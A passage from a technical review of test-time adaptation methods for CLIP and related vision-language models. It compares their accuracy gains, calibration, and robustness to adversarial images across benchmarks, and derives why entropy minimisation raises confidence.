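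In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) made an earlier version of this argument, mostly about CLIP models adapted with a few labelled images. Previous work on ordinary classifiers had attributed overconfidence to an increase in the norm of the logits (the length of the vector they form). Murugesan and colleagues show that a larger norm does not always raise confidence. If the logits are 25, 24 and 22, adding 10 to each increases the norm but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling them widens their range (the largest minus the smallest) from 3 to 6 and raises confidence from 71% to 88%. In their experiments, adapted models had a smaller norm than zero-shot CLIP but a wider range. Their simplest remedy rescales each image's logits to the range they had before adaptation.

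In a footnote, they extend this reasoning to TPT, since a wider range also lowers entropy. The objective and rescaling views can therefore both explain TPT's overconfidence, but their proponents disagree about whether to change the training or correct the result.

Liang and colleagues also criticise C-TPT, O-TPT and similar methods for improving calibration while reducing TPT's accuracy gain. Some of these methods end up close to zero-shot CLIP, which needs no adaptation, on both measures. CoTS is limited by its target, zero-shot CLIP's confidence, which is a good target on most of the usual datasets but a poor one on ImageNet-A with the ResNet-50 encoder, where zero-shot CLIP is badly overconfident.

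### The defence view

Few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most use one of a small number of public versions, which attackers can download too. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *R-TPT* that this makes attacks more likely but also makes a defence possible, because the attacker doesn't know what processing the deployer has added. Randomly altering an attacked image weakens the attack, so the altered copies still contain useful evidence. R-TPT gives more weight to copies that resemble one another and almost none to the attacked original. It still minimises entropy, but most of its robustness comes from combining the copies.

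Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, use a different property of attacked images, which they call "false stability". A little random noise shifts the image vector of an attacked image less than that of a normal one. When an image shows this sign, their method adds a perturbation that moves the vector away from where the attack put it. The method changes the image rather than the model, so it is test-time adaptation only in a loose sense. Average accuracy on normal images falls slightly while robust accuracy rises, which is the reverse of the exchange in the trade-off view. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends this counterattack to several views of the image.

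Some of the critics have also proposed repairs. Jian Liang and Ran He co-authored R-TPT, which proposed a defence, then the TTA-VLM benchmark, which reported widespread losses, and later CoTS, which proposed a correction for one of those losses. Lijun Sheng is the first author of R-TPT and the benchmark. This overlap makes it less likely that the views reflect rival camps, but it also means that the three papers aren't independent checks on one another. For example, R-TPT lists the same robust accuracy as ordinary accuracy on Aircraft for every method, and the benchmark has a similar anomaly. Xing and colleagues, who weren't involved in these papers, found that even a mild attack lowered CLIP's accuracy on Aircraft from 20% to zero. The robust accuracies for Aircraft in R-TPT and the benchmark were therefore almost certainly measured on images without an attack.

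### What each view predicts

Only the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues covers all four properties. Italics in the table mark predictions that follow from a view's reasoning but that its holders have not tested.

| View | Calibration | OOD detection | Robustness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Usually worse | Usually worse | Little or none unless the method combines views | Worse, especially with attacked images |
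| Objective | Worse with entropy minimisation, much better with a suitable replacement | Worse with entropy minimisation, equal or better with a contrastive loss | No prediction | Better with a contrastive loss |
| Rescaling | Worse, but a correction restores roughly the zero-shot level | *Roughly the zero-shot level after correction* | *Correction makes no difference* | *Correcting the output makes no difference* |
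| Defence | No prediction | No prediction | Better | *No loss if the method treats each image separately* |

The rescaling predictions for robustness and stability follow from the correction leaving every predicted class unchanged. They apply to CoTS alone. Liang and colleagues also propose a version that combines views of an image, which could change the predicted classes on attacked images.

### Where the views part

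Each view depends partly on how much accuracy adaptation adds. Sheng and colleagues call the gains over TPT small, whereas Liang and colleagues' argument depends on the gains over zero-shot CLIP being small. Lafon and colleagues report gains of 15 to 20 points on images with artificial noise, blur and other corruptions, which TTA-VLM does not include. With gains that large, a moderate loss of calibration could be acceptable, and the argument that adaptation barely changes the quality of the predictions would no longer hold.

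The objective view doesn't easily explain calibration error in methods that have no entropy loss. Three such methods, MTA, TDA and ECALP, had a higher average calibration error than zero-shot CLIP in TTA-VLM, and ECALP's was the highest of any method. C-TPT does minimise entropy, but it stayed closest to zero-shot CLIP's calibration on the fine-grained datasets. Choi and colleagues can attribute this to C-TPT's extra term, but the errors of the other three methods need another explanation. Logit range is a plausible one, because adding similarities from a cache to CLIP's scores can widen the gaps between classes without any training. Liang and colleagues also found that CoTS reduced TDA's calibration error.

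Whether the damage can be reversed without a drawback depends partly on what counts as one. CoTS leaves accuracy unchanged but adds about a quarter to TPT's running time. Choi and colleagues object that corrections after adaptation need labelled images from the target data. This is true of ordinary temperature scaling, but neither CoTS nor the 2024 method of Murugesan and colleagues uses labels. A more serious question is whether the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure. Choi and colleagues report that their objective makes the model less certain on wrong answers in particular. CoTS is designed to match zero-shot confidence, so it has no obvious way to separate right answers from wrong ones better than zero-shot CLIP does.

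Calibration, robustness and OOD detection do not always worsen together, which complicates the trade-off view. In the benchmark, R-TPT was among the most robust methods but was less well calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. Inflated confidence also need not harm OOD detection, provided that known images still receive higher confidence than unknown ones. If the properties vary independently, fixing one is little evidence that the others are fixed, and CoTS's success on calibration would not address the benchmark's findings on memory or attacks.

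The defence view depends on what the attacker knows. In both 2025 papers, the attacker has the weights of the deployed CLIP model but computes the attack without accounting for the test-time processing. In the R-TPT paper, Sheng and colleagues argue that this is realistic because attackers rely on public models and don't know the deployer's algorithm. However, both teams have published their code, and an attacker who suspects one of these defences can include it when designing the attack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can get around test-time defences for conventional models, and they list this as a limitation of their own method.

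## How much accuracy adaptation adds under equal conditions

The papers that introduced these methods do not reliably show how much accuracy adaptation adds. Sheng and colleagues point out that most of them copied competing methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods, even though model checkpoints, prompts and test procedures differed. A new method could therefore appear to beat TPT only because it started from a better prompt.

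### What TTA-VLM holds constant

For the TTA-VLM benchmark, Sheng and colleagues ran eight episodic and seven online methods in one codebase on the fifteen usual datasets. Every method starts from the prompt "a photo of a [class]". The episodic methods all receive the same 64 views of each image, and the online methods receive the images one at a time in the same order. The benchmark excludes methods that need outside help, such as a language model to describe the classes or an image generator to make extra views.

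Each method keeps the learning rate and other settings that its inventors recommend, which is reasonable but doesn't put every method at its best. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied TPT's learning rate on ImageNet-A and got accuracies between 47.4% and 52.7%, with 52.0% at the usual rate. Accuracy also depends on the choice of views. TTA-VLM uses AugMix throughout, but in Huang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-A, switching to plain random crops raised accuracy from 52.0% to 53.8% for TPT and from 58.5% to 62.0% for TPS.

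### The gains on CLIP

The table gives average accuracies from TTA-VLM on the ten fine-grained datasets and the four ImageNet variants, for two of CLIP's image encoders. Sheng and colleagues ran DMN twice, once with a single view of each image and once with many.

| Method | Uses | ResNet-50, fine-grained | ResNet-50, variants | ViT-B/16, fine-grained | ViT-B/16, variants |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
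| Zero-shot CLIP | one view | 55.84% | 40.70% | 63.71% | 57.20% |
| TPT | many views | 57.80% | 43.83% | 64.85% | 60.80% |
| MTA | many views | 56.82% | 43.89% | 64.86% | 61.53% |
| ZERO | many views | 55.76% | 44.24% | 63.92% | 62.48% |
| TDA | one view, memory | 58.10% | 42.24% | 66.29% | 58.62% |
| DMN | one view, memory | 57.99% | 41.02% | 66.18% | 57.78% |
| DMN | many views, memory | 58.10% | 44.48% | 66.76% | 62.52% |
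| ECALP | one view, memory | 59.38% | 42.45% | 67.95% | 58.86% |

On the fine-grained datasets, TPT adds 2.0 points with the ResNet-50 and 1.1 with the ViT-B/16. (The benchmark paper's text gives TPT's accuracy with the ResNet-50 as 55.7%, which would be worse than no adaptation, but its results table gives 57.80%, which matches the average of the ten accuracies listed there.) ECALP has the highest average of all fifteen methods on these datasets with both encoders, beating zero-shot CLIP by 3.5 points with the ResNet-50 and 4.2 with the ViT-B/16. The order is different on the ImageNet variants, where ZERO gains 5.3 points with the ViT-B/16, TPT gains 3.6 and ECALP gains only 1.7.

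The two runs of DMN suggest that most of the apparent difference between episodic and online adaptation on the ImageNet variants comes from how many views a method uses. On the variants, memory alone adds 0.6 points with the ViT-B/16, and the views add another 4.7. On the fine-grained datasets, memory adds 2.5 points and the views add 0.6.

One dataset in each group has an outsized effect on these averages. ZERO's accuracy rises by 12.0 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 on each of the other variants. ECALP gains 13.5 points on EuroSAT. Without EuroSAT, ECALP's average gain falls from 4.2 points to 3.2, and TDA's falls from 2.6 to 1.6. For tasks such as classifying dishes or car models, the likely gain is one to three points.

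Sheng and colleagues conclude that progress since TPT has been limited. Results on fine-grained datasets strongly support this for episodic methods. No later episodic method beats TPT with the ResNet-50, and only MTA does with the ViT-B/16, by 0.01 points. MTA is still the better choice of the two because it takes less than a third of the time. The conclusion fits the ImageNet variants less well. Six of the seven later episodic methods beat TPT on them with the ViT-B/16, by up to 1.7 points. With the ViT-B/32, a transformer that divides the image into coarser patches, ZERO gains 5.6 points over zero-shot CLIP, while TPT gains only 2.7.

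### SigLIP and models tuned beforehand

SigLIP has the same two-encoder design as CLIP but uses a sigmoid training loss instead of a softmax loss. Before adaptation, it is much more accurate than CLIP, at 73.89% on the fine-grained datasets. TPT raises this to 74.12%, but the other seven episodic methods lower it, including ZERO by 2.5 points and RLCF by 5.0.

Much of the average loss again comes from one dataset, EuroSAT, where ZERO lowers accuracy from 41.3% to 24.5%. Without EuroSAT, MTA, TTL and TPS improve average accuracy, though by less than half a point. SigLIP does benefit on the ImageNet variants. ZERO raises its average accuracy there from 67.3% to 72.4%, mostly because of a 16.8-point gain on ImageNet-A, but brings no gain on sketches. Sheng and colleagues tested only episodic methods on SigLIP, so their results don't show whether memory would help on the fine-grained datasets,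 as it does with CLIP.

They also adapted CLIP models that other researchers had already tuned with labelled images. CoOp learns the prompt vectors from such images, and MaPLe learns vectors for both encoders. Both models had seen 16 labelled images per ImageNet class. Tuning alone brought them only slightly above plain CLIP on the fine-grained datasets, to 56.20% for CoOp (ResNet-50) and 64.63% for MaPLe (ViT-B/16). TPT then added 0.9 points to CoOp and 0.7 to MaPLe, and four of the eight episodic methods made MaPLe worse. RLCF was the one episodic method with a clear gain on CoOp, of 2.1 points, but it cost MaPLe 1.7. (On TeCoA, an adversarially trained model, all but one of the episodic methods tested lowered accuracy.)

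TPT on top of CoOp reaches 57.12%, which is less than TPT reaches on plain CLIP, so tuning on labelled ImageNet images did not improve TPT's accuracy on these datasets. It did on ImageNet itself, where Huang and colleagues measured 60.2% for TPT alone, 63.5% for CoOp alone and 64.7% for the two together. Combining tuning and adaptation can therefore be more accurate than either alone when the labelled images show the classes the model will be tested on.

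Sheng and colleagues say that both kinds of method combine poorly with tuned models. That seems too harsh for the online methods, since ECALP adds 2.3 points to CoOp and 3.2 to MaPLe. However, ECALP with MaPLe (67.79%) is no more accurate than ECALP with plain CLIP (67.95%).

### Images corrected and images newly broken

A small gain doesn't mean that adaptation changed few predictions. Some images go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and accuracy records only the difference:

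$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{adapted}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{zero-shot}} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang and colleagues counted how often TPT with the ViT-B/16 corrected wrong answers and how often it broke right ones. On datasets such as ImageNet and EuroSAT, fewer than 10% of the adaptations corrected a wrong answer. Across the fifteen datasets, the share was typically about 5% or less. On ImageNet, TPT raised accuracy from 66.72% to 68.88%, a net gain of 2.2 points. If it corrected 5% of the images there, it must have broken 2.8%, and a system that adapted only the images TPT corrects would reach 71.7%.

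The paper proposes cross-augmentation similarity (CAS) to choose which images to adapt on. Before any adaptation, CAS takes the most confident views among the 64 and computes the share that predict the same class as the original image, with more weight on views whose probabilities resemble the original's. If the share is high, the system keeps the zero-shot prediction. The reasoning is that TPT pulls the prediction towards what the confident views have in common, so views that already agree with the original can only confirm it. An unweighted count of agreeing views works almost as well.

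Jiang and colleagues used CAS to skip adaptation for 85% of the ImageNet images. TPT's accuracy rose from 68.88% to 69.03%, and its running time fell from 7.8 hours to 2.6. All of TPT's net gain on ImageNet therefore comes from the other 15% of images. The time saved depends on how much computation the method needs. ZERO still has to compute all the views, so skipping cut less than half an hour from its 5.4 hours.

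CAS is much better at finding images that adaptation won't change than at separating corrections from new errors, because either side may be right when the views contradict the original prediction. On the Pets dataset, for example, CAS had an AUROC of 95.6% with TPT. This is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen corrected image as more in need of adaptation than a randomly chosen other image. Yet average accuracy across skip rates was 87.3%, compared with 87.6% when images were skipped at random. TPT lowers accuracy on Pets in TTA-VLM, and CAS selects the images whose predictions TPT is likely to change. On ImageNet, too, an improvement of 0.15 points is far from the 71.7% in the example.

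Jiang and colleagues also compared TPT, R-TPT, ZERO and STS. They infer that the need for adaptation depends mainly on the image, not on the method, because any two of these methods gave the same result, corrected or not corrected, on more than 90% of images. That figure alone is not enough to support the inference. If each of two methods corrects 5% of the images, their results match on at least 90% even when they have no corrected image in common, because neither corrects the rest. The overlap among only the corrected images would show whether the inference holds, but the paper doesn't report it.

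### What produces the gains

Huang and colleagues, who had no part in TTA-VLM, built a second benchmark with more than 20 methods and took TPT and TPS apart on ImageNet-A. They varied one component at a time:

- **More views.** With a single gradient step per image, increasing the number of views added 3.8 points to TPT and 7.5 to TPS.
- **Discarding uncertain views.** Keeping the most certain 10% instead of all 64 raised TPT from 49.1% to 52.0% and TPS from 50.8% to 58.5%.
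- **More gradient steps.** Going from one step to 20 raised TPT from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. TPS rose only from 58.5% to 59.2%.

They conclude that the views and the way a method selects them matter more than the optimisation. This is clear for TPS, but for TPT the two contributions are closer than the paper suggests. The 19 extra steps added slightly more than the extra views did, although few users would accept the extra computation. Methods that optimise nothing, such as MTA and ZERO, are better evidence. In the same benchmark they average 60.8% and 60.9% on the ImageNet variants, compared with 59.9% for TPT, and the order is the same in TTA-VLM.

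Selection works because the model tends to be more accurate when it is more certain. Across batches of images, average entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.93. Filtering by the largest class probability worked nearly as well for TPT as filtering by entropy. Huang and colleagues also replaced TPT's training objective with three alternatives (training on the model's own predicted labels, a contrastive loss and rewards from a CLIP model), and none matched the accuracy of entropy minimisation. They didn't measure calibration, so these results don't show that entropy is the best objective overall. But anyone who replaces it to improve calibration has to show that accuracy doesn't fall.

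### Which methods suit which shifts

The second benchmark also covers ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet pictures with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Huang and colleagues used the most severe of its five levels. Their averages for the ViT-B/16 are:

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet variants | Fine-grained | Corruptions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
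| TPT | prompt | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
| TPS | class vectors | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| ZERO | combination of views | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |
| ECALP | memory | 60.21% | 68.03% | 29.76% |
| OnZeta | memory | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| DeYO | normalisation layers | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |

On the fine-grained datasets, the two benchmarks agree to within 0.2 points for zero-shot CLIP, TPT, MTA, TDA and ECALP. The five best methods on these datasets all keep a memory. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that specialised classes may lie far from what CLIP learned, so a method has to see many images from a dataset to work out how its classes differ. They argue that the ImageNet variants show familiar classes in an unfamiliar way, so several views of one image can be enough.

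Other results match less well. OnZeta leads the fine-grained column with 69.4%, but in TTA-VLM it reaches 65.8% and trails ECALP. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since Huang and colleagues ran OnZeta with seven templates and TPS with class descriptions written by GPT-4. With those descriptions, TPS gets 54.3% on the texture dataset DTD and 80.7% on Pets, compared with 46.0% and 87.4% with TTA-VLM's single prompt. Sheng and colleagues also tested several templates on DTD, which raised ZERO's accuracy by 3.1 points and zero-shot CLIP's by 0.9. Changing the prompt's wording can therefore affect accuracy as much as adding an adaptation method. C-TPT's results are more puzzling, since it beats zero-shot CLIP on both groups in TTA-VLM but falls below it on both here.

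The pattern of small gains does not hold on corrupted images. TPT adds nothing on average, and on images with Gaussian noise it lowers accuracy from 13.3% to 8.9%. ZERO lowers it to 3.8%. All the views of an image inherit its noise, so agreement among the confident ones is probably weak evidence that their prediction is correct. DeYO, designed for ordinary image classifiers, gains 9.5 points over all corruptions. It adjusts the layers that standardise the image encoder's internal signals, which noise and blur disturb directly, and keeps its adjustments from one batch to the next. Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, had already found that methods designed for vision-only models can make CLIP more robust to distribution shift. TTA-VLM includes no such methods.

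However, DeYO's gain may depend on the encoder. BATCLIP, which also adjusts normalisation layers, raises accuracy on corrupted images from 25.5% to 30.9% with the ViT-B/16. With the ResNet-50, it lowers accuracy from 11.3% to 3.2% on corrupted images and from 58.2% to 36.4% on ordinary ImageNet images. Huang and colleagues give no ResNet-50 results for DeYO.

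## Why minimising entropy makes CLIP overconfident

The objective view blames TPT's overconfidence on its entropy loss. Differentiating the entropy of a single prediction shows how the loss raises confidence.

### The gradient contains no label

Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$. Raising one logit raises that class's probability and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = p_c(\delta_{ck} - p_k)$$

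where $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $c$ and $k$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the entropy $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_c(\log p_c + 1)\,p_c(\delta_{ck}-p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

The terms that come from the "+1" cancel because the probabilities sum to 1, leaving only the model's own probabilities in the gradient. By contrast, cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a labelled image, has the gradient $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

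Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a step of size 1 changes each logit by $p_k(\log p_k + H)$. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which have an entropy of about 1.03. The table compares an entropy step with a cross-entropy step for an image whose true class is class 2.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change in logit, entropy step | +0.17 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
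| Probability after entropy step | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Probability after cross-entropy step | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The entropy step gives the same result whichever class is correct. In this case it lowers the probability of the true class.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) note in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* that the step raises the logit of every class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is 0.36 here. Several classes can exceed that threshold, but the leading class's logit always rises the most because both factors in $p_k(\log p_k + H)$ are largest for that class. Its lead over every other class therefore grows, unless the prediction is already certain or the classes are exactly tied.

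Suppose CLIP gives these probabilities to 100 images and is right on 50 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. After the step, it makes the same 100 predictions and is still right on 50, but its confidence is 56%. If it had been right on 56, the same step would have made it perfectly calibrated. Sharpening usually hurts calibration because zero-shot CLIP is already close to calibrated on most of the usual datasets. Where CLIP is underconfident, sharpening can help, which may be why TPT slightly lowered ECE on Caltech101 in tests by Liang and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues.

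A very small change in cosine similarity produces this effect. Class 1's lead over class 2 grew by 0.22 in the logits. CLIP divides cosine similarities by 0.01 to get logits, so the lead in cosine similarity grew by only 0.0022.

### How TPT applies the loss

TPT computes the entropy of an average over views, which changes the gradient. With $\bar p$ for the average and $B$ for the set of retained views, Sukumar and Thayasiyam derive the gradient for class $c$ in view $j$:

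$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{jc}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c'} p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}\log\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_{c'}}$$

Each term compares class $c$ with one rival. The product $p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}$ is large only if the view assigns substantial probability to both classes, and the logarithm pushes the update towards the class with the higher average probability. A view with all its probability on one class contributes nothing, because at least one of the two probabilities in each product is zero. TPT therefore keeps the views with the least influence on the gradient, because it selects those with the most confident predictions.

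The formula still contains no label, and the views don't have to agree for the loss to fall. The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the views plus a term for their disagreement, so a step can reduce the total while increasing the disagreement. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed a case with three views and four classes in which the loss fell from 1.0714 to 1.0699 while the disagreement rose from 0.3709 to 0.3714. These are tiny changes in an artificial example, and a loss of zero would require full agreement. But TPT takes one step and usually stops far short of zero, so a lower loss doesn't prove that the views agree more.

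When the average is nearly tied between two classes, the logarithm in the formula is close to zero, and so is the gradient. TPT still takes as long a step on such an image as on a clear one, because of how it uses its optimiser. It adjusts 2,048 numbers in the prompt with AdamW, which normally scales its steps using a history of past gradients. Because TPT resets AdamW for every image, there is no history, and the first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient component. For a near-tie, the direction of that step may depend on a tiny difference between the two classes.

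Changing the prompt moves all the class vectors together, so the logits don't follow their individual gradients exactly. In Sukumar and Thayasiyam's measurements, a logit moved in the direction predicted from its gradient only 61.5% of the time. The derivation explains why TPT tends to raise confidence, but the size of the increase has to be measured.

TPT's update rarely changes which class has the highest average probability. In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Farina and colleagues found that this class stayed the same for 91.2% of images in ImageNet-Sketch and 96.8% in ImageNet-R, with ImageNet and the other two variants in between. They also proved that the top class can't change if the update removes all the entropy and the class's initial probability is larger than the amount it loses. A single step doesn't remove all the entropy, so these percentages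 are better evidence than the proof.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam found the same pattern in accuracy. On ImageNet-A, selecting views raised the accuracy of the averaged prediction by 18.94 percentage points, while the gradient step lowered it by 0.03 points. They conclude that developers can delete the step. That makes sense for a system that outputs the averaged prediction, but TPT outputs its prediction for the original view. The step can still raise TPT's accuracy by moving that prediction towards the class best supported by the other views, though the same update also makes the prediction more confident.

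### Confidence on right and wrong answers

Choi and colleagues found that TPT lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 when the prediction was correct and 0.44 when it was wrong. In the three-class example, a fall of 0.44 would raise the leading class from 50% to about 82% if the other two kept their ratio. (With hundreds of classes, the same fall can raise confidence less, because some of it may come from unlikely classes losing probability.) Entropy should fall more for correct predictions, and it did, but the difference of 0.06 is small compared with the overall fall. A good objective would affect correct and wrong predictions quite differently, as Choi and colleagues' replacement does.

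On the texture dataset DTD, TPT's wrong answers had a mean confidence of 0.609. For a perfectly calibrated model, there is a limit to how high that figure can be. If $P$ is the confidence of a calibrated model, a share $P$ of its answers at that level are right, and its overall accuracy is the mean of $P$. The mean confidence on its wrong answers is therefore

$$\frac{E[P(1-P)]}{1-E[P]} \;\le\; E[P] = \text{accuracy}$$

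TPT's accuracy on DTD was 46.7%. A calibrated model with that accuracy would have a mean confidence of at most 0.467 on its wrong answers, but TPT's was about 0.61, 14 points higher. For TPT's overall mean confidence to match its accuracy, its correct answers would have to average only 0.31, about half the confidence of its wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues also found that in 20.9% of cases, the class predicted from the augmented views differed from TPT's prediction for the original image, so the loss was sharpening a different prediction from the one TPT returned.

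This mismatch makes confidence hard to control but doesn't explain why it goes up. If the average prediction across views is "fox" and the prediction for the original view is "cat", raising the probability of "fox" should usually reduce the confidence in "cat" until the prediction flips. Overconfidence is easier to explain in the other 79.1% of cases, where the loss raises the probability of the class that TPT goes on to predict. Aligning the two predictions would not be enough to fix calibration, because the prediction for the original view could become as overconfident as the average.

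### Logit range

Entropy minimisation also widens the logit range, which Murugesan and colleagues blame for overconfidence. In the three-class example, the highest logit rose by 0.17 and the lowest fell by 0.12, so the range grew from 0.92 to 1.20.

Their proof considers what happens when all the logits are multiplied by a number $a$ greater than 1. The confidence of the leading class $k$ then depends on its leads over the others:

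$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}\exp\bigl(-a(z_k-z_j)\bigr)}$$

Every lead $z_k-z_j$ is positive, so a larger $a$ shrinks every term in the sum and raises the confidence.

TPT has to change the directions of the class vectors rather than simply multiply its logits, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and CLIP's temperature is fixed. Different vectors can move by different amounts, so the range of the logits may be a poor guide to confidence, since it ignores every class between the highest and the lowest. Logits of 25, 24 and 15 give a confidence of 73%. Logits of 25.5, 23 and 15.5 have the same range of 10 but give 92%, because the gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 2.5.

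This helps to explain why restoring the logit range reduces calibration error so little. When Liang and colleagues restored it for TPT with the ViT-B/16, average ECE fell only from 11.30% to 9.94%, a drop of about a fifth of the error that TPT had added. Substituting zero-shot CLIP's confidence removed much more, so the wider range accounts for only part of the overconfidence. With hundreds of classes, the lowest logit usually belongs to a class that has almost no effect on the confidence, which depends far more on the gap between the highest logit and the next few.

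The same loss can cause very different amounts of overconfidence, depending on which parameters a method changes and how large its steps are, because the loss alone doesn't determine how far the logits move. TPS and TPT share a loss, but in the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, TPS had an average ECE of 21.2% on the fine-grained datasets with the ResNet-50, compared with 11.3% for TPT.

### Methods that keep a memory

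TDA, DMN and ECALP have no entropy loss, yet all three were less well calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on the benchmark's fine-grained datasets. The extra views that some methods use can't be the whole reason, because TDA and ECALP use one view of each image, and DMN's average ECE was higher with one view (16.5%) than with many (12.9%).

TDA computes a second set of scores from stored images and adds them to CLIP's logits. Adding logits multiplies the odds between classes. If the margins between classes are the same in both sets, adding the scores has the same effect as doubling CLIP's logits. In the cat example, that raises confidence from 71% to 88%.

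Multiplying the odds requires independent evidence, which the memory doesn't supply. CLIP chose the labels of the stored images, and its image encoder determines how similar the new image is to them. If CLIP mistakes one breed of dog for another, the memory may contain earlier images with the same mistake, and the system then counts one piece of evidence twice. This explanation fits the design of TDA, but no one has tested how much of its calibration error comes from double counting. TDA doesn't always worsen calibration, since its ECE on ImageNet-R was 0.88%, slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's 0.98%.

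ECALP is even more overconfident. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For ECALP with the ResNet-50, that sum is between 98% and 100% on ImageNet and each of its four variants. The clearest case is ImageNet-A, where accuracy is 22.3% and ECE is 75.8%. ECALP must therefore be almost certain about nearly every image, including the hard ones.

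This looks like a problem of scale. ECALP's scores come from spreading labels through a graph, so a difference of 1 between them may not mean the same as a difference of 1 between CLIP's logits. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave accuracy unchanged, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to notice the mismatch.

### Training on rewards

RLCF trains on rewards instead of entropy, but its average ECE on the fine-grained datasets was 20.3%, nearly twice TPT's. In the simplest form of this kind of training, a model maximises its expected reward, $J=\sum_c p_c r_c$, where $r_c$ is the reward for answering with class $c$. The gradient is

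$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k(r_k-\bar r), \qquad \bar r=\sum_c p_c r_c$$

If the reward for each class is the logarithm of its own probability, then $\bar r = -H$ and the update is $p_k(\log p_k+H)$, which is the entropy step. Entropy minimisation is therefore a special case of the reward-based update, in which a class's reward rises with the probability the model already assigns to it.

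An outside reward can correct a wrong prediction, which entropy minimisation seldom does, but doesn't prevent overconfidence. Expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the class with the highest reward, so a class that scores only slightly better than the next class should still end up with a probability of 1 if training continues long enough. RLCF may make CLIP more overconfident than TPT does because it can take several steps per image. Farina and colleagues used three steps for RLCF in their comparison on ImageNet and its variants.

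### Selecting confident views

Averaging predictions over views should lower confidence if it changes it at all, because the probability of the average's top class can't exceed the views' mean confidence and is lower whenever the views have different top classes. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) reports this effect in models for microscope images of tissue. Averaging over flips and rotations lowered confidence. This improved ECE in 26 of 36 model-dataset combinations for the specialised histology models, which tended to be overconfident, but it made some well-calibrated general-purpose models underconfident.

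That experiment kept all the views. TPT and ZERO keep only the most confident 10%, and Farina and colleagues showed that CLIP is overconfident on those views even without tuning. They made 64 random crops and flips of each image, kept the six most confident, and measured zero-shot CLIP's calibration on them as if they were ordinary test images. ECE rose sharply on ImageNet and all four variants, entirely because of overconfidence. Accuracy was about the same as on the original images or higher, but on the satellite images of EuroSAT it fell from 42.0% to 35.2%.

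Farina and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the augmentations, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of augmenting the image from the effect of keeping only the most confident views. Keeping only those views can cause overconfidence by itself. Suppose CLIP's confidence is spread evenly between 40% and 90% across views for reasons unrelated to the object, and its accuracy is 65% at every confidence level. Mean confidence over all the views is then 65%, which matches the accuracy. Among the most confident tenth, mean confidence is 87.5%, but accuracy is still 65%.

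With real views, confidence does carry some information about correctness. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that, with the ViT-B/16, a correct view of an image had lower entropy than an incorrect one 79% of the time, averaged over six datasets. But the figure was only 50.3%, no better than chance, on images where the averaged prediction was wrong and at least one view was right. These images make up between 49% and 73% of all errors. To make sure that their choice of images hadn't produced the result, they used half of each image's views to identify the errors and the other half to measure the ranking. On such images, selecting confident views raises confidence without reliably finding the right answer, so the wrong average looks more certain than it should.

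The selected views also affect TPT, because its loss sharpens their average prediction. Some of TPT's overconfidence may therefore come from this selection and not from the gradient step. Similarly, when Liang and colleagues added an average of confident views to models that other methods had already calibrated, accuracy rose but calibration could get worse. ZERO's vote counting prevents one extremely confident view from deciding the result, but the share of votes would be a crude measure of confidence, because it is 100% even if all six selected views make the same mistake.

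MTA's average ECE was 12.2%, slightly worse than TPT's. This is harder to explain, because MTA trains nothing and averages the views' image vectors without selecting them by confidence. Part of the cause could be that the average of unit vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than 1. Cosine similarity divides by that length, which enlarges the differences between class scores. With 64 equally weighted views whose vectors have a cosine of 0.8 with one another, the differences grow by about 12%. In the cat example, that raises confidence only from 71% to 73%, so there is probably another cause.

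### Overconfidence before adaptation

Some of the overconfidence on ImageNet-A exists before adaptation. With the ResNet-50, TPT raised ECE from 21.3% to 31.1%, so about two thirds of the final error was already there. Another classifier misclassified all of these photographs, so many probably have obvious features that point to the wrong class.

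## How much calibration is lost, by method, dataset and model

Sheng and colleagues measured calibration for eleven of the fifteen methods in TTA-VLM, using CLIP with the ResNet-50 encoder. The table shows each method's average accuracy gain over zero-shot CLIP, in percentage points, and its average ECE. It omits C-TPT, which was designed to protect calibration.
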